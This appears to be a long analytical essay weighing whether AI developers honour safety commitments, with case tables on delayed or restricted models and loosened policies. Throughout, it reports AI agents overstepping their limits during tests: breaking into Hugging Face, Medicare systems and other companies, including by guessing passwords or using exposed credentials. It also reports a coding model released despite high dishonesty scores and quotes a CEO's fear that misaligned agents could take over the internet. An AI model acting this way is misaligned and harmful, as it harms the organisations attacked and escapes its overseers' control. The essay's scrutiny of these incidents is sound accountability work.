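| GPT-6 Astra: delay and restrictions | Yes: the Critical threshold | Yes, after early doubt | Unknown; no release date to compare | Yes |
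| Pause in training with tools, September | General principles only | A minor escape | 11 days of work on the strongest models | Yes, under heavy scrutiny |
| GPT-6.1 Astra: launch cancelled | In part: loose promises about deception and unacceptable risk | Yes, on OpenAI's account | Probably material, but much reduced | Yes |

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Astra's replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, while raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and days before Anthropic's stock market debut. OpenAI rated the new model Critical for hacking, and it was the company's first public model rated High for its ability to speed up AI development, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). The cancellation led to a safer product if GPT-6.2 Astra clearly passed the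 tests its predecessor failed, but it was little more than a seven-week postponement if OpenAI quietly accepted a lower score. An outsider would need both models' results on the same tests to know which happened.

OpenAI also kept GPT-6 Astra on sale after the AI Security Institute's report. There may be good reasons for treating the two models differently, since customers get GPT-6 Astra with monitoring that can stop unauthorised actions, and the institute's attacks took place in simulations. But withdrawing a model that businesses already use is harder than cancelling an unreleased one, and OpenAI has not yet had to decide whether to withdraw a flagship model during this period of scrutiny.

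### Telling the people affected

The companies have a worse record of telling people that a test harmed them than of delaying models. Delaying a model protects people from future harm, but good faith also requires a company to tell anyone a test has already harmed, even if nobody would otherwise find out.

OpenAI handled the Hugging Face break-in reasonably well once it understood what had happened. On 20 July it connected its agents to the break-in. It notified Hugging Face and announced its involvement the next day. But Hugging Face had already made the intrusion public on 16 July, and investigators might have traced it to OpenAI even if the company had said nothing.

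In Australia, by contrast, OpenAI's agents gained access to systems belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and Jackson writes that the company seemingly did not tell officials for weeks. OpenAI was reviewing its models' activity then and may have needed time to confirm what it had found. But a government that runs a health system needs an early warning much more than a complete one, because it has to check which records the agents saw, change passwords and close the security gap before someone with worse intentions finds it. Officials could have started that work on the first day with an incomplete message.

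The delay is probably better evidence of OpenAI's disposition than its quick announcement about Hugging Face. Australian officials may not have known about the problem, so OpenAI had to volunteer it. Telling them would have embarrassed the company and perhaps led to an investigation, but it wouldn't have stopped a launch or lost much revenue. OpenAI was still slow to tell them, though it took a more expensive step that same season.

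This may be because a cancelled launch involves a company's most senior people, while a notice to a foreign agency can wait in a lawyer's inbox. By 23 October, OpenAI had told over 100 affected organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). That is good evidence that it was looking for bad results, though by then reporters, politicians and prosecutors were watching.

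On 18 September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had broken into three companies in May during a test of its hacking skills. The model guessed passwords in one case, and in the other two it found passwords and other credentials in a public repository. KTVU reports that Google disclosed the attacks after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. By then, the story would have come out even if Google had stayed silent, so an opportunistic company would also have confirmed it. The confirmation is therefore weak evidence of openness.

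Google's four months of public silence are harder to interpret. Google may have taken a while to notice the intrusions, as OpenAI did, and it may have told the three companies privately, which would have let them repair their systems. But other developers were running similar tests during those months and could have checked their own containment if they had known that a Gemini model had got out.

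On 5 August, it became public that one of Meta's Muse models had broken into another company during a hacking test run by Irregular, an outside security firm. Meta blamed a misconfiguration that had given the model access to the internet. If that is right, the test was set up incorrectly, but the model still attacked a real company when it had the chance. An honest account would need to cover both the set-up and the model's behaviour, because another misconfiguration could lead to another attack.

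### Models that Google and Meta held back

Meta also delayed a Muse model in 2026. In September, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attributed the delay to safety and security concerns while suggesting that the industry did not need to slow down together. His explanation may well have been true, but it also served Meta's interests, because a company that wants to avoid outside limits benefits from showing that it can restrain itself. Readers can't tell from a general reference to safety whether the model failed a test, what standard Meta applied or what Meta lost by waiting, and a company can give the same reason for a model that is late or disappointing.

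Google shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro, and at the end of September it announced Gemini 4 Argon with restricted access at first. There is no good public evidence that a safety result caused either decision. Developers also drop models that are too expensive to run or that a better model will soon replace, and they often start with a few customers when computing is scarce. When GPT-6 Astra crossed a threshold, OpenAI named the threshold and the functions it was restricting as a result. Google has given no similar explanation, so neither of its decisions should count for or against its good faith.

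## What has Anthropic given up by holding models back?

Anthropic has delayed or restricted its own models at least six times. Its clearest sacrifice was keeping Claude Mythos from the public for about four months in 2026, when it believed it was ahead of its rivals. A later delay got far more attention because Anthropic announced it eleven days after listing on the stock market, and its shares rose. That delay is weaker evidence of good faith, since the model had not failed any test and the public had never seen the original schedule.

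### The first Claude and Opus 4

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because the technology was so new that it wasn't sure the model was safe. Claude reached the public in March 2023. Without the delay, it might have appeared in the autumn of 2022, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT and became widely known. In hindsight, this may have been the most expensive delay in Anthropic's history. But nobody knew in 2022 what a chatbot would be worth, and the delay shows restraint only to the extent that Anthropic thought it could make money by releasing Claude sooner. Anthropic also had no published safety standard at the time.

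In May 2025, Anthropic's safety framework required stricter safeguards for any model that could substantially help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic had not established that its new model, Claude Opus 4, could do this, but it could no longer rule this out, so it adopted the safeguards as a precaution. Fifteen months later, OpenAI treated its early evidence about Astra the same way.

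The safeguards filtered conversations about weapons and made the model harder to steal. They required extra computing and presumably blocked some innocent questions from biologists, but the launch went ahead. Anthropic had made its rule easier to follow by doing much of the work in advance, as Lark could have done in the spring. That was sensible, but it means we can learn little from this case about what the company would do if it had to give up a lot to follow the rule.

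### Four months without Mythos

Anthropic revealed Mythos in April 2026 but kept it from the public, partly because it considered the model's skill at getting past cyber defences too dangerous to release (Fortune, 2026). On 9 June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards. In October, Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post that is otherwise very critical of the company, quotes his post.

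The lost sales are hard to estimate. Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026. If a fifth of that rise came from Fable, which is a guess, four more months of sales at the same rate would have brought in about $1.4 billion. Losing its lead may have hurt Anthropic more, since a customer who builds a product around a rival's model may not come back.

Some of this loss would have happened anyway, because a developer needs time to test a finished model and prepare it for customers. Anthropic could not have sold Mythos on the first day of February. Announcing that a model is too good at hacking to release is also effective advertising, as it was for Astra. By June, investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion.

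No published rule seems to have required Anthropic to wait. The thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy do not cover hacking, and The Next Web reports that in February Anthropic dropped its older pledge never to train a model without adequate safeguards. The case therefore fails the first condition, but it also means Anthropic can't have waited merely to avoid being caught breaking its word.

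Anthropic held Mythos back for four months, which is harder to explain as opportunism than a few weeks' delay, when an opportunistic company might have fixed the worst problems and enjoyed the publicity. If 70% of committed companies and 30% of opportunistic ones would have waited as long (these are guesses too), the decision raises the probability that Anthropic is committed from 50% to 70%. The corresponding figure for OpenAI after it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra is somewhat lower, at 62%.

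The restriction did not fully work. According to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group got access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. This reflects on the company's security more than on its good faith.

### Who restricted Fable 5

The US government restricted Fable 5 after its release, according to *AISN #75*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. Anthropic had decided that Mythos 5, the same model without safeguards, posed too great a cyber risk for public release. If users could easily get Fable 5 to ignore its safeguards (a jailbreak), they would have something close to Mythos 5. A week before Fable 5's launch, President Trump had signed an executive order asking developers to give the government new models 30 days before general release.

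Anthropic may have lost sales because of the restriction, but it did not choose to lose them, so the case fails the fourth condition. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and at other times is left no choice by events in ways that aren't obvious. Fable 5 belongs in the last group. The case does show that Anthropic thought the safeguards were good enough for a public launch and that officials were less confident. An outsider would need the results of the jailbreak tests to judge who was right.

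Anthropic had been quietly giving weaker answers to certain requests made to its most capable model, and Fortune reported that it changed this practice after customers objected. A weaker answer to a risky request can be reasonable, but a company that hides the downgrade also hides one way its safeguards make the product worse for customers.

### The July review and the summer pause

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic announced that Claude had broken into three unnamed organisations. Its staff had found the intrusions by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs, as KTVU reports.

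Three intrusions among so many runs would be easy to miss, so the review is good evidence that Anthropic was looking for bad results. Anthropic also seems to have disclosed the intrusions without being asked, whereas Google confirmed its own model's intrusions after a newspaper asked. But OpenAI's announcement had given companies everywhere a reason to search their records for similar attacks, so staying silent was riskier than it had been a month earlier.

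Anthropic then paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks, according to Fortune (2026). It also moved about 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams, gave safeguard and security work to researchers who normally train new models, and stopped developing new product features. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old work.

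The engineers' time was a small part of what Anthropic gave up. Even at $1 million a year each, 150 engineers would cost about $3 million a week, while Anthropic was taking in $1.3 billion a week. The unbuilt features and delayed research probably mattered more, although existing products stayed on sale throughout. As with OpenAI's pause that summer, Anthropic was protecting itself as well as other people, and no published rule had specified which incidents would stop training.

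Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that the temporary slowdowns were a good first step. But he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions, and said serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

### The September essay

On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. Amodei gave two reasons. First, AI had been speeding up its own development since the summer, and he feared it could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. Second, there was the Hugging Face break-in. He thought a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, and that every leading developer should act as if the incident had happened to it.

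He also explained why he had not supported a slowdown in 2023. Models then were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could have learned little from them about preventing such behaviour. By 2026 there was plenty to study, and he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, developers would let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access close to an employee's. Second, companies and governments in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, they would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to taking the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did.

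The other two steps would require Anthropic to give up much less than delaying alone would. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. That is a good reason to want one, but it also means that Anthropic gives up almost nothing by calling for it. A company that is ahead may even benefit if everyone slows down together.

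Ten days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. The release was consistent with the essay, which said pacing would not mean halting training or technical progress, but it shows that the essay had not yet obliged the company to hold anything back. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that some readers took the essay for a marketing ploy ahead of the stock market listing, while others thought pacing was nowhere near enough. He chose to take Amodei's worries at face value.

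### Going public

In the weeks before a company lists its shares, new products can raise the offering price and bad news can lower it. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

But according to Tech Trenches, Anthropic also disclosed in the version of its prospectus published on 26 October that it had recently decided to delay pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month, to protect it better against theft. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a language model, in which it learns its basic abilities from a huge amount of data. Anthropic listed the delay among the risks to investors and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to its competitors.

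This is almost certainly the delay that Amodei announced to the wider public on 30 November. If so, the company decided on it while it still had $81 billion of shares to sell, and Amodei did not invent it after the listing to lift the share price. Having decided on the delay, Anthropic had little choice about disclosing it, because a company that hides a material risk from investors can face lawsuits. But it could have kept the training run in November and had nothing to disclose. Investors were not put off. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* reports that Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 it had first proposed.

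### Three holds in the November essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out principles for a federal law on the most advanced AI and described what Anthropic was already doing voluntarily. He wanted developers to assess a model's risks before training it, using it internally, or selling it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, embedded evaluators would check the companies' practices, and the authorities could block models whose safeguards had not kept up with their abilities. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor.

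The essay mentions three separate holds, which several reports mixed up. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that Anthropic was delaying the release of its latest model by six weeks, but the six weeks apply to the training of a model that does not exist yet.

Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for that model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wanted the company "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety," the Associated Press reported in a story carried by WPXI. He said no security incident or specific concern had prompted the delay. Anthropic would use the time to protect the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) and improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as people intend). If Amodei was not satisfied by January, the delay would continue.

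Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic now requires its most sensitive models to run on computer clusters that few people can access, and that it is reviewing its pretraining data and reinforcement learning environments. The company has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety work and is moving more than 100 others. These changes are more convincing than the delay alone, because the company could not easily have used the same people to improve its models at the same time.

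In the second hold, Anthropic paused the general release of some new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that check conversations for signs of dangerous use. Johnson quotes Amodei as saying that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require," and that the pause had delayed some launches. Unlike the pretraining delay, this hold followed a failed test and held back finished products. But press accounts don't identify the models or the launch dates that slipped. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 only three weeks before the essay, so the pause must have begun after that or applied to other models.

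Anthropic also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. This may have slowed its research, since by the company's own measure Claude leads 26% of its AI research and development. Customers could not see the restriction, so it had little value as advertising. But after the summer Anthropic also had a selfish reason for it, because a badly behaved model could damage the company's own systems first.

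### What six weeks are worth

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. That is a fair point, since six weeks would be almost half of a three-month lead.

The delay looks smaller when measured in revenue. Suppose the next model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 5% from its first day on sale, the same guess as for GPT-6.1 Astra. Launching it six weeks late would then cost Anthropic about $390 million, or roughly 0.6% of a year's revenue. The loss could be much larger if customers left for a rival.

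The loss could also be smaller. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic continued its smaller research projects, which would make up for some of the lost time, though by no means all of it. Pretraining also takes a huge number of chips, and the company could presumably use some of them to serve customers during the pause. And a training run that starts with better data and fewer security holes may go more smoothly. METR had also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as quickly as a year earlier. At that rate, a year with six weeks missing would still produce about as much progress as 92 weeks at the previous year's pace.

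Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. It can still use the model for safety and security research during that time. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. He presents the 14-day wait as an experiment and a first step, and a company might well fall behind if it were the only one to wait 90 days. But if safety requires roughly 60 to 90 days, the difference shows how much safety Anthropic is prepared to give up to stay competitive.

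### Why the shares rose

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, closing at $106.45. Based on the share count implied by the listing, the rise added about $260 billion to the company's value, hundreds of times the $390 million it might lose in sales. If investors were rewarding the delay, it was hardly a sacrifice.

The rise has several other explanations. The index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to some of its main share indexes at the close of trading that day, and funds that track an index must buy the shares of any company that joins it. In *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indices*, Wang (2026) cites one estimate that index funds as a whole could buy more than $19 billion of Anthropic's shares in the first month, and another that they could buy 29% of the shares sold in the listing. In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*,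 Nolan (2026) reports that the price rose about 7% when the market opened. More than half of the day's gain therefore came later.

Index buying is not a complete explanation either. MSCI had announced the change ten days earlier, so other investors could have bought in advance. SpaceX's shares fell nearly 7% on the day it joined a different index, the Nasdaq 100 (The Standard, *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride*, 2026).

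The shares were also recovering from a sharp fall. They had dropped to $73.85 on 25 November, according to *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026), and had regained 24% by the last close before the essay. Investors also liked other things in the essay. Amodei wrote that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own, which Claude helped it write quickly, and shares in the software companies Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell that day, as Mynavi News reported. The delay had been in the prospectus for five weeks, so careful investors already knew about it.

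The rise therefore can't show that investors reward safety delays, though it does suggest that this one didn't frighten them. Anthropic's motives should be judged by what it expected to lose when it made the decision, in October or earlier, when it couldn't have known what the shares would do on 30 November. The next delay will be harder to interpret, because executives at every AI company have now seen a rival announce one and gain a quarter of a trillion dollars in market value in a day.

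### The critics and Anthropic's reply

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining begins. Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough, and no outsider appears to check the 14-day wait. The blogger still believes the company moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. METR had staff inside Anthropic until late October and may have seen the schedule, but readers of the essay have to take the company's word for the dates.

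The same post argues that Anthropic's warnings repeatedly come close to a launch or a fundraising event, though it concedes that it can't prove anyone planned this. The pattern is less suspicious than it looks, because if a company has 20 such events a year at random times, a random date has about a 68% chance of falling within ten days of at least one.

It is more damaging that Anthropic had been privately promoting a weaker proposal to Congress than the one in the post. In October, Politico reported on the draft bill, which would have let the government ask a judge to halt a model only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It would also have overridden some state safety rules. Six weeks later, Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. Anthropic may have changed its mind, since one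 of its policy staff had said within days of the report that the company would revise the part about state laws.

Some critics object to Anthropic's work as a whole. Days before the listing, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. On the day trading began, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters, demanding a ban on AI systems that improve themselves. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety, spoke to them. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months, some of them because they thought it had pushed the industry closer to such systems. A six-week delay does not resolve this objection. The protesters might accept that Anthropic keeps its promises and still think that what it promises to do is reckless, even after a short delay.

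Amodei replies that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build the technology first and its benefits are too great to give up. He argues that a careful company at the front can influence others, because when job candidates choose Anthropic for a safety practice and tell its rivals so, the rivals become more interested in that practice. He also writes that Anthropic has "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" at many points, and that it would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. thezvi sees no explanation of how the company would find that out.

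The argument for staying in front could be right, and the delay of Mythos supports the claim about giving up a lead. But the argument also gives Anthropic a safety reason for almost anything it does. Anthropic could describe holding a model back as being careful, and launching one as keeping the influence that lets it make others careful. An observer therefore learns little from the reasons Anthropic gives.

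| Case | Standard stated beforehand | Result that failed it | Net cost of acting | Real option to do otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Claude delayed, 2022–23 | No | None known | Large in hindsight, but hard to foresee | Yes |
| Safeguards for Opus 4, May 2025 | Yes: the weapons threshold | In doubt, and treated as a failure | Small; the launch went ahead | Yes |
| Mythos withheld, February–June 2026 | None for hacking | Hacking skills that Anthropic judged too dangerous | High, less the publicity | Yes |
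| Fable 5 restricted, June 2026 | Unclear | Concern about jailbreaks | Unknown | No: the government decided |
| Some training paused, summer 2026 | General principles only | Three intrusions, so a failure of containment | Several weeks of some research and product work | Yes, under scrutiny |
| Pretraining delayed, November 2026 | No | None | Perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars | Yes |
| General release of some models paused, 2026 | Not published | Yes: the misuse classifiers | Unknown | Yes |
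| Internal use of one model limited, 2026 | Not published | Unclear | Slower research | Yes |

The pause in general release could be the best evidence, because a safeguard failed and the company delayed products it was ready to sell. Anthropic could let outsiders judge the pause by publishing the classifiers' scores, the score it required and the launch dates it moved.

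## What happened to safety promises when they became expensive to keep?

Anthropic and OpenAI both loosened important safety promises as keeping them came closer to requiring sacrifices. Anthropic usually published the new text and its reasons for the change. OpenAI loosened a promise openly at least once, but it also reportedly failed to deliver something it had promised, without announcing a change. This doesn't prove bad faith, since some of the early promises were badly written. But anyone who relied on the original wording would have misjudged what the companies would later feel bound to do.

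### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. Models at higher levels needed stricter safeguards. If its models became more capable faster than it could put the matching safeguards in place, Anthropic said it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" (Anthropic, 2023).

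Anthropic also ruled out the most obvious excuse, writing in a footnote that the fact that rivals' models posed a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to." Its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, described the pause as perhaps the most notable part of a set of rules that the company was "unilaterally adopting".

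The pledge required almost no change from Anthropic at the time. The company placed its best model, Claude 2, at level 2 and already used many of the safeguards for that level. It expected the rules for level 3 to become "difficult, binding constraints" within a year or two.

A year later, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and found four small failures, which it lists in its public log of revisions (Anthropic, 2026). For instance, it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some of its tests had left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities. Outsiders would probably never have noticed the three-day delay, so admitting it is decent evidence of honesty. But Anthropic dealt with three of the four failures by changing the policy, and it extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. It argued that the shorter interval led to rushed, lower-quality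 tests, which may well be true.

### Eight days before Claude Opus 4

Anthropic made two more changes in the spring of 2025, shortly before it released its first model with level 3 safeguards.

In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its evaluations for level 4 before it first trained a level 3 model. It dropped that promise on 31 March 2025 because it had found that dangerous capabilities did not emerge in neat groups. On the same day, it added a higher threshold for weapons and split its threshold for automated research in two, which partly fulfilled the old promise. It left the details of the level 4 safeguards for a future update.

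On 14 May Anthropic narrowed its level 3 security standard, which protects a model's weights from theft. The old standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a foreign government. The new one excluded "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders". Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider as anyone with lasting access to the systems that process the weights, or anyone who could request temporary access. The standard therefore no longer covered theft by the employees best placed to steal a model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May.

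Anthropic called this a minor revision. It argued that amateurs who wanted help with a weapon were more likely to get it by tricking the public version of a model than by obtaining stolen weights, and that few employees could steal the weights. The argument has some merit, but a thief can remove the safeguards from a stolen model and give copies to everyone, so one dishonest employee might be enough to give many amateurs that help.

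Missing the standard could have been very expensive, because Anthropic's policy required it to delete the model's weights if it could not meet the standard even with temporary measures. Anthropic expected this to happen rarely. It explained in its changelog why it preferred the narrower standard, but did not say whether its security would have met the older one, so outsiders can't tell whether the change let it avoid delaying Opus 4 or was only a minor edit to a footnote.

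### The pledge after February 2026

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of one of its entry-level researchers, a threshold in its safety policy. It admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and involved more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of the policy, which replaced that threshold and withdrew the general pledge to pause.

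Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company still promises to keep its level 3 safeguards against ordinary chemical and biological weapons. But the strictest safeguards are now mostly recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It promises to delay development and deployment in only two situations:

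- Anthropic is ahead. It has built or is about to build a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". It will then delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead."
- Its rivals are careful. It has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. Anthropic will then delay until it can "meet or exceed the overall risk reduction posture of these competitors".

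If a rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it but "will not necessarily delay".

"Highly capable" here covers only models that pass the threshold for automated research. A model that could help experts design a new biological weapon, but could not speed up AI research enough to pass that threshold, would trigger neither promise.

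The two situations also leave a large gap between them, because Anthropic has not promised to wait if it does not know how far its rivals are behind it, or if a single close rival is careless. Lark, the invented company, had a rival three weeks from launching when Lark's own model failed a test. Under a rule like Anthropic's, Lark could have decided that it had no significant lead and launched on time. A company loses most by waiting when its rivals are close, so the new promise applies mainly when the company has little to lose by keeping it. Anthropic would reply that a delay also achieves least when a careless rival is about to release something just as dangerous.

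The policy has changed several times since. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause in other situations. In the 8 July version, Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases. Nobody could show that the company had broken this promise, because it could strongly consider pausing and still decide to continue.

The July version made the research threshold harder to reach. Anthropic now specifies that the threshold is not met if AI tools dramatically speed up research but other factors slow it down by the same amount, so that overall progress stays steady. Its reason is that the threshold is supposed to detect runaway acceleration. But the promise to delay depends on the same threshold, so the change narrows that promise too.

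### OpenAI's fifth of its computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It gave the team four years and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date". This was an unusually concrete promise because it committed a specific share of computing power, one of an AI company's scarcest resources.

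The team lasted less than a year. In May 2024 its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI, and the company disbanded the team. Leike wrote publicly that his group had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests and that it had never come close to receiving 20%. OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work across its research groups.

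OpenAI did not specify how much of the promised 20% the team would get each year, so it could have argued that most of it was due later. That defense no longer held once OpenAI disbanded the team, which could then not receive the rest.

Growth is a poor excuse for this failure. OpenAI had promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, not a fifth of whatever it acquired later. If a company triples its computing power every year (an invented rate), a fifth of the original amount is only about 7% of the total after one year and 2% after two. The promise therefore became easier to keep as OpenAI grew, at least as a share of its computing power. Unlike Anthropic, which published its revised policy, OpenAI didn't publish a revised promise for people to criticise. Without the resignations and the reporters' sources, the public might still believe that the team got the computing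 power it was promised.

### The clause about careless rivals

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025 and added an exception. If another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements", the company wrote. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall danger, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

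These conditions make the clause less alarming than the first sentence suggests, and the promise to announce any adjustment is particularly useful. OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause so far. But the company decides for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, and it will know much more about its own. It also has a motive to assume that its rivals' safeguards are weak.

OpenAI released o3 the next day. Steven Adler, the former safety researcher who had wanted OpenAI to admit if it was skipping its tests of fine-tuned models, pointed out that the new framework no longer required those tests for most models. OpenAI had left this out of its list of changes. Dropping an expensive test may be reasonable, but because of the omission, only someone who compared the old and new frameworks would notice.

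A company can also reinterpret a rule without changing the text. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for hacking. The release is one of the main examples in Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, published by the Midas Project, which campaigns on the conduct of AI companies.

According to Gallagher, the High rating should have triggered safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Adler and the blogger thezvi read the text and found it unambiguous. Nobody outside OpenAI had the authority to settle the question before the launch.

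### Sixteen companies and the White House

In July 2023, the White House began collecting voluntary promises from AI companies, including promises to test models for danger, protect their weights and report their limitations. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed by the end of 2024.

The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect threats from insiders. A company got a point if it had published enough evidence to show it had kept its promise. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest. The average company scored 53%.

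| Company | Overall | Testing by red teams | Security of model weights | Reporting by third parties | Public reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 100% | 67% | 100% | 71% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 100% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| Google | 77% | 67% | 33% | 50% | 86% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 33% | 67% | 100% | 71% |
| Amazon | 67% | 33% | 33% | 50% | 86% |
| Meta | 67% | 67% | 0% | 50% | 71% |
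| Apple | 13% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 14% |

The other nine companies scored between Apple and Meta, with IBM the highest of them at 53%. The companies did worst on securing model weights, averaging 17% or 23%, depending on which of two conflicting scores for the software company Palantir is correct. Their second-weakest area was encouraging outsiders to report faults, at 34%. Every company published its models' capabilities, which also helps advertise them, but only Google and Inflection got the point for giving their trust and safety teams real power.

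These scores measure what companies disclosed. A company that protected its model weights well but didn't say so scored zero, even though there are sensible reasons to keep security measures private. The researchers also gave credit for a good step even if the company did something else that undermined it, and they ignored news reports. OpenAI therefore came first in a ranking that covered 2024, the year it disbanded its superalignment team and compressed its tests of GPT-4o into a week.

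The ranking is useful for finding companies that did not do even the easy things, but it is very weak evidence of what a company would give up for safety. Among the leading developers, only Anthropic got the point for its insider threat programme, and less than five months after the scoring period ended, it narrowed the range of insiders its security standard had to withstand.

### The frameworks promised at Seoul

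At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy is hard to reconcile with that second promise, although a company that chooses its own thresholds has a lot of freedom to decide what the promise requires.

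Most of the leading developers published something in time. Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders, and Gallagher notes that a fuller version followed in August, six months late. METR's list of published frameworks at the end of 2025 covered 12 companies, including some that had joined after Seoul. Six of the original signatories were not on it: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Most of them were not building frontier models, so they may have thought a framework pointless. Still, writing a document is about the easiest thing a company can promise, so failing to do it is more informative than doing it.

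xAI's framework soon produced something closer to a plain breach than the better-known launches of those years. It contained a clear limit. The company would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%. xAI explained that the limit did not apply, because the model was for writing code. Gallagher objects that a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it works on its own, as coding models often do. The standard was public, the result was well past it, and xAI could have waited. The net cost of waiting is unknown, but it would have been a delay to one specialised model.

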